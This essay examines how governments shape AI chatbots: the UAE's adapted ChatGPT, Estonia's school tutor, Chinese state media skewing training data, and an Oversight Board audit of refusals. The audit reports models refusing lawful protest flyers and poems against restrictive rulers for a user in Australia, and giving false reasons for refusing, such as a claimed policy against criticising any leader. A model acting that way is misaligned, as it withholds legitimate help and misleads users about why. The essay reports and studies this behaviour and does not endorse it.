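The claim about the political line comes from one unnamed person and describes what the UAE wanted, which OpenAI may not have agreed to. The parties were still working out the details. But OpenAI's method could make a model follow such a line. OpenAI adapts a finished model with further post-training instead of building a new one, and Bhatia and colleagues found that training on example answers at that stage can quickly change a model's stance on political subjects.

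The global version of ChatGPT would remain available in the UAE, and OpenAI plans to tell users there when the law restricts a reply, which is consistent with its rules. Albergotti gives the example of a country that bans the promotion of LGBTQ+ content, where someone who asks about gay rights might get no answer, only a message explaining that the request violates the law.

The adapted version is harder to judge because OpenAI officials said it was for the government's own use. Suppose an Emirati official asks it to summarise foreign criticism of the country's courts, and it spends one sentence on the criticism and ten on the government's reply. In ChatGPT, this would break the rule on the balance of facts. OpenAI states that rule only for its own consumer products, so it may not bind a tool that a government provides to its staff. The ban on manipulation applies everywhere, but OpenAI would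 have to decide whether a slanted summary is manipulation.

The difference would matter more if a government offered such a tool to the public. OpenAI has proposed providing "customized ChatGPT to citizens" of partner countries, in coordination with the US government. An Emirati who uses a chatbot on a government website might reasonably assume it follows the same rules as ChatGPT.

By November 2026 OpenAI's business in the UAE had grown well beyond this project. *OpenAI deal to cut Abu Dhabi government processing times* (Essaid, 2026) reports that the company's partnership with Abu Dhabi's government began early that year. *Abu Dhabi Signs Four OpenAI Deals, Starts Pilot Toward An 'AI-Native' Government* (Free Press Journal, 2026) reports that on 2 November the two sides announced agreements on government services, energy, investment and education. The government project converts regulations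 into a form that AI systems can read and use for routine checks. It started with a single pilot on food imports, in which officials make the final decisions and can trace each AI assessment to a regulation. G42's subsidiary Inception42 also signed a five-year agreement with OpenAI to spread AI through government, business and education. The announcement did not describe a chatbot with an Emirati political outlook, so the agreements neither confirm nor refute the account of the political line.

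The UAE has unusual bargaining power. MGX, an Abu Dhabi investment fund, bought shares in OpenAI in October 2025, and Al-Monitor's *OpenAI's Altman signs UAE energy, government deals amid Gulf funding push* (2026) reports that OpenAI was seeking more money from Middle Eastern investors when it signed the November agreements. MGX was also a lead investor in Anthropic's February 2026 funding round, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic Deals Power Abu Dhabi's $100 Billion AI Bet* (2026). The UAE can also use its own models. Arafa's *Talking your language* (2026) reports that an Abu Dhabi university and Inception42 have developed Jais 3, a model for Arabic and its dialects.

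These investments give developers a reason to accommodate the UAE's government that they don't have to accommodate, say, Emirati dissidents, though they aren't evidence that the UAE has changed any model's answers. OpenAI's *Introducing Stargate UAE* describes the programme behind the partnership as "rooted in democratic values", but the programme's first partner is a federation of hereditary monarchies whose residents cannot vote out the people negotiating for them.

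### Estonia's school chatbot

Estonia has also adapted ChatGPT under a government agreement with OpenAI, but more of the process is public. Its AI Leap programme covers all 154 upper secondary schools, with about 20,000 students in the pilot year. GovInsider's *Estonia exercises sovereignty in its ministry-led AI movement for schools* reports that the education ministry, university researchers and OpenAI adapted the app together. Ivo Visak, who runs the programme, says that if the state didn't steer the use of AI in schools, the market and private companies would.

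Estonians decided how the Estonian app should behave, and an American company helped to produce that behaviour. Ordinary ChatGPT writes an essay on the Greek gods when a student asks for one, while the Estonian app first asks what the essay is for and whether the student is short of time. According to Apolitical, a website for public officials, Estonian educational psychologists wrote 19 criteria for a good tutor's behaviour, such as helping a student plan and asking them to explain their reasoning. The programme continuously tests the app against these criteria and adjusts it when it falls short.

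Some other changes are small but could matter a great deal. Visak says students use chatbots rather like diaries, mixing homework with personal troubles. A student in danger needs the Estonian emergency number, 112, and the names of local support services, but a model trained mostly on American text may suggest calling 911. This kind of localization corrects an error without favouring anyone's politics.

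Estonia also secured terms that individual users could hardly have negotiated. The Innovator's *Focus On AI* reports that Estonia's agreements with OpenAI and Google forbid the companies to train their models on students' data and require them to store it in agreed data centres. Visak says a new law also treats students' chats as private correspondence, which teachers may not read without consent. Because of the training ban, OpenAI cannot learn Estonian values by training on these chats. Local experts make the correction instead, by writing down what they want and checking whether they get it.

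The programme's team changes the app's instructions in response to feedback, and the University of Tartu is running a randomised trial with Stanford University and OpenAI that draws on chat logs. Researchers can learn from these logs how students use the app without anyone training a model on them. Developers who rely on deployment could therefore argue that the people running the programme still learn from its use, but the resulting changes stay in one country's product, and the next general model starts without them.

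The pilot is weak evidence that the adaptation works. Trial results were still due when Apolitical described the programme, and OpenAI is helping to evaluate its own product. OpenAI (2026) stated in May that ChatGPT Edu reached more than 20,000 Estonian students. Apolitical reported lower figures for March, when 7,700 students had activated accounts and just under half of those students used them each week. Estonia is nonetheless extending the programme to vocational schools, according to Eurydice, the European Union's education information network.

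Estonia's choice of partners was also limited. Officials wanted a European chatbot and negotiated with the French company Mistral, but concluded that its product wasn't ready. A country whose language has about a million speakers is in a weaker bargaining position than the foreign developer it needs.

OpenAI's education programme also includes the UAE, Jordan and Kazakhstan. Estonia's government secured its own terms, and other countries are not guaranteed the same ones. Another ministry could use the same arrangement to set criteria for how a chatbot should discuss the nation's rulers.

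### How state media get into a model

A government can also influence a model without talking to its developer. A government that controls what newspapers and websites publish controls much of the text in its language that models learn from. *State Media Control Influences Large Language Models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, *Nature*, May 2026) traces this influence from the training text to the answers of commercial models, using China as its main case.

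1. They looked for text that the Chinese state had scripted or curated in CulturaX, the collection of web text that Sahu and colleagues also examined. They compared runs of five words and found substantial overlap in 3.1 million Chinese documents, or 1.64 per cent of the total. That was 41 times the share from Chinese-language Wikipedia. Among documents that mentioned political leaders or institutions, the share was as high as 24 per cent.
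2. They gave commercial models the first half of distinctive phrases from state-coordinated media. The models completed 3 to 10 per cent of them correctly, at least as often as they completed phrases from ordinary web text. The companies had therefore probably not removed this material from their training data.
3. They trained an open model, Llama-2-13b, on additional state-coordinated documents. After only 6,400 documents, its answers to political questions in Chinese were more favourable to the government than the original model's almost 80 per cent of the time, where 50 per cent would mean no change.
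4. They asked commercial models the same questions about China in Chinese and in English. Nine people who didn't know which answer was which judged the Chinese one more favourable to China in 75.3 per cent of comparisons.

The first step also shows why a developer can't solve the problem by blocking government websites. Only about 12 per cent of the matching documents came from known government or news sites, according to UC San Diego's *Governments May Shape What AI Chatbots Say*. Other sites had copied the rest. An article written to a government's instructions can reach a model through a blog, an app or a discussion page that looks independent.

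The third step is the only one that tests cause and effect directly. Good Authority's *State media control impacts the output of U.S.-based LLMs*, an account by the researchers, gives an example. When they asked in Chinese whether China was an autocracy, the original model said yes, while the retrained model said no and called China a democracy. State-coordinated text had a larger effect than other Chinese media or general Chinese web text, so training on more Chinese does not fully explain the change.

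The experiment probably exaggerates the effect in ordinary training. The researchers point out that models are more influenced by text they were trained on recently, and here the state-coordinated text came last. Llama-2-13b was also small and old by 2026. But the effect spread to other languages, most strongly to those with similar writing systems, so Chinese state media may also affect the answers people get when they write in other languages.

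Waight and colleagues then tested whether the pattern extended beyond China. According to *Cross-National Audit*, the methods section of the project's website, the test covered 37 countries whose main language is spoken mostly within their borders. Some accounts give the number as 38 because some charts add China for reference, using data from the separate Chinese study.

For each country, the researchers asked models about 135 political questions in English and in the local language. They translated the answers so that an AI judge could compare each pair in both languages, and asked it which answer reflected better on the government, leader or institution. The score is the share of judgements in which the local-language answer was more favourable:

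score = ½ × (share when the judge read both answers in English + share when it read both in the local language)

If the local-language answer won 66 per cent of the comparisons in English and 62 per cent of those in the local language, the score would be 64 per cent. A score of 50 per cent would mean that the language of the question made no difference. Scores tended to be higher in countries with less press freedom, and countries with the freest media showed little difference between languages.

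The original audit used models that their companies had largely retired by the time the study appeared, so the researchers repeated it with newer ones, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and found the same pattern. Unlike the original, the new audit left out any question that a model refused in either language. This matters little for GPT-5.5, which refused 2.5 per cent of the questions, but DeepSeek V4 Pro refused 33.6 per cent, so its score may largely leave out the most sensitive subjects.

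The researchers stress that the comparison between countries is only a correlation. Countries with little press freedom differ from others in many ways, and some of their governments may really be popular. Press freedom elsewhere could also contribute to the pattern. *The Democratic Paradox in Large Language Models' Underestimation of Press Freedom* (2025) suggests that journalists in free countries fill the training data with criticism of their own governments, while authoritarian governments suppress such reporting. The Chinese experiment makes the influence of state media a plausible explanation, but it can't show how much of the pattern in other countries is due to that influence.

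These findings make it harder to tell whether a model has become less culturally narrow. Suppose a developer trains a model on more Vietnamese text and its answers about Vietnam's government become more favourable. Those answers may be closer to Vietnamese survey responses, since the people surveyed have read the same press and may be careful about what they tell an interviewer. The developer could count this as a cultural correction, even though the model has partly learned the government's account of itself. The state probably has less influence on text about marriage or ageing parents, since governments usually care more about what people publish on politics.

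Languages with little text online are especially exposed to state media. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026), which assembled 118 million state-media articles, found that state media made up as much as 17.8 per cent of web data in Uyghur, the language of a minority in western China. Regional builders recommend collecting all the text that can be found in neglected languages. A developer that did this for Uyghur would collect a great deal of official writing about Uyghur speakers.

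State media can also reach users through the articles that a chatbot looks up and cites. *Who Owns Digital News, and Who Gets Cited* (2026) examined 2,961 citations of domestic outlets in 16 countries, all from answers to questions asked in the national language. The AI systems cited state-controlled outlets 1.65 times as often as commercial ones with the same share of readers. State outlets received about as many citations as their traffic would predict, while commercial outlets received 61 per cent of the number predicted from theirs. The difference seems to come more from under-citing commercial news than from over-citing state media. In a second dataset, the difference was too small to distinguish from chance.

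Good Authority reports no evidence that governments had set out to influence language models in this way. They controlled the press for older reasons. But now that so many people ask chatbots political questions, governments have another reason to flood the web with favourable text. China also regulates models directly, requiring companies to restrict politically sensitive content, according to *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*.

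### Refusals that cross borders

A restriction written for one country can affect people elsewhere. Someone in Brisbane can legally hand out flyers criticising the king of Thailand, but a chatbot may refuse to help write one. The Oversight Board tested this with ten models from six companies, sending requests in English from an Australian internet address. It asked about five places that punish criticism of their rulers (Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey) and five that don't (Chile, Japan, Taiwan, the United Kingdom and the United States).

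For each place, the Board chose four targets: a named leader, a public office, an institution and the government in general. It sent each model seven requests about each target, repeated each request five times, and received 13,524 usable replies. Two of the requests were for a protest flyer and a critical poem. The models refused these 34 per cent of the time for the restrictive places and 14 per cent for the others.

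The averages conceal large differences between models.

| Model | Refusals for freer places | Refusals for restrictive places |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 16% | 59% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 7% | 35% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1% | 30% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0% | 30% |
| GPT-5.2 | 23% | 24% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0% | 0% |
| Grok 4 Fast | 0% | 0% |

Google made both Gemini models, but only one treated the two groups of places differently, which suggests that a company can avoid the pattern whatever its models learn from the web. GPT-5.2, a fairly cautious model, refused almost equally often for both groups, so a model can be cautious without giving more protection to rulers who punish their critics.

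The models often gave false reasons for refusing. Claude Sonnet 4 refused all five requests for a flyer against Saudi Arabia's crown prince, at least once on the ground that it could not criticise any specific political leader. It then wrote all five flyers against Donald Trump and all five against King Charles. Gemini 3 Pro cited Thailand's law against insulting the monarchy, which doesn't apply to a user in Australia. The Board warns that such explanations don't show what caused a refusal. They can also lead a user to believe in a company policy that doesn't exist.

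The Board says it cannot identify the cause. Text from the web, safety training and deliberate restrictions could all contribute. Taiwan's result is hard to explain by national law alone, because Taiwan protects political speech but had the fifth-highest refusal rate of the ten places. The two Claude models refused most often there. They may have learned to treat anything connected with China's claim to Taiwan as dangerous, but the test can't confirm this.

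Concern for users' safety may explain part of the pattern. The Board also asked models whether there were good reasons to protest against a government. Models were more likely to answer no for restrictive places, and 57 per cent of the recorded reasoning behind those answers mentioned risk, compared with 12 per cent for the freer places. A warning about arrest is more useful to someone in Riyadh than to someone in Brisbane, but refusing to write the flyer doesn't help either of them decide whether to protest.

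When the models gave an opinion, they were more likely to recommend supporting the freer governments, and they often cited human rights when they declined to recommend the restrictive ones. The results therefore don't mean that the models favored the restrictive governments. A model can express liberal values and still refuse to help people act on them. Neither Han and Liu's survey questions nor those of Haslett and colleagues would reveal this combination.

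The Board used few prompts and chose the ten places deliberately, so its averages don't describe the world. It also tested the models only in English, and through business interfaces rather than consumer apps. Waight and colleagues' results suggest that a Thai who asks in Thai might get a different answer than an Australian who asks in English.

The Board can make binding decisions about posts on Facebook, Instagram and Threads, but it can only make recommendations to AI companies. It asks them to publish how they respond to government requests that affect their models, and to tell users when a law or government pressure has shaped a reply. Meta funds the Board through an independent trust, and one of the tested models was Meta's. The Board says Meta had no part in the research.

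### Raters, communities and users

The people who rate a model's answers rarely set the criteria. A developer could replace its raters in Ohio with raters in Hyderabad and still instruct them to reward replies that put the user's independence first. The new raters would then choose the replies that best told users the decision was theirs. Hiring local raters corrects a model's values only if they can apply their own standards or help write the guidelines.

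Estonia's psychologists had that second kind of influence because they wrote the criteria the app had to meet. AI Singapore's "culture owners" both supply data and check answers, though they do so for a government-backed programme. In both cases, experts speak for everybody else. An Estonian psychologist may know very well how to teach planning but have no special authority over what a teenager should believe about family or God.

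Control over data is a different power from control over guidelines. Estonia's agreements let it withhold its students' conversations from training, which comes close to a veto, but students rely on the ministry to use this power for them. Agarwal and colleagues' proposal would give local groups a similar power over cultural data. A group that can refuse access can also ask for something in return, such as the right to test the finished model.

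Users can also leave. The staff member who oversees technology at one Tallinn high school told The Innovator that most students wanted to keep the programs they already used. Albergotti points out that users in countries with strict censorship may switch to open models on their own devices, and that others will find ways around a commercial model's restrictions. The option to leave limits how far a government or company can push its preferences, but it does less to correct a model, because leaving doesn't tell the developer what was wrong.

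### Whether governments should have a say

Anyone who opposes a role for governments has to explain why a company in California should decide instead. Estonians can vote out a government whose schools use a bad chatbot, but they have no vote on OpenAI's rules. Elected governments can also negotiate for people who have little power on their own. Estonia obtained privacy terms, local emergency advice and a role for its own experts. A small language community that relied on the market might have got none of these.

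A useful model also has to account for differences between countries' laws. The legal age of marriage, the rules for registering a marriage and a widow's share of an inheritance all depend on where a couple lives. A chatbot that applied Californian family law in Hyderabad would give bad advice, and few people would call correcting it censorship. Democracies also restrict some speech through public laws that courts can review. Germany, for example, bans Holocaust denial, and many Germans think the law expresses their values.

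One argument against state involvement is that some governments have no such mandate. The planned chatbot might reflect a political outlook that Emirati residents did not choose at an election. Even an elected government represents a majority at best, and the aunt, her niece and a religious minority may disagree with it for different reasons. Governments also have their own interest in political questions, and they can describe criticism of themselves as foreign to the national culture. A ministry has less to gain from abusing its control over a chatbot's teaching style than over the chatbot's account of the last election.

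A good test of a change is whether the people it affects can find out about it and challenge it. Whether the government was elected is a weaker test, because elected governments can also try to silence critics. Estonia's private-correspondence rule passes the first test, since parliament can amend it in public. OpenAI's promise to disclose omissions made for legal reasons would help ChatGPT users, but they may still have no safe way to object. A political line built into a government's own tool would fail if neither the government nor the developer published it.

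The restriction should also apply only in the country that imposed it. A company can follow Thai law in Thailand without restricting a user in Brisbane, much as social media companies block a post in one country while keeping it available elsewhere. This is easier to do by filtering finished replies than by training, which changes the model for everyone who uses it.

Disclosure works for restrictions that a government has requested. It does little about the influence of state media in the training data, because there is no government request to disclose and no official to question. A developer would have to look for that influence, for instance by asking the model the same political questions in several languages before each release. It would then have to decide whether the answers in Vietnamese reflect what Vietnamese people think or what their newspapers are allowed to print.
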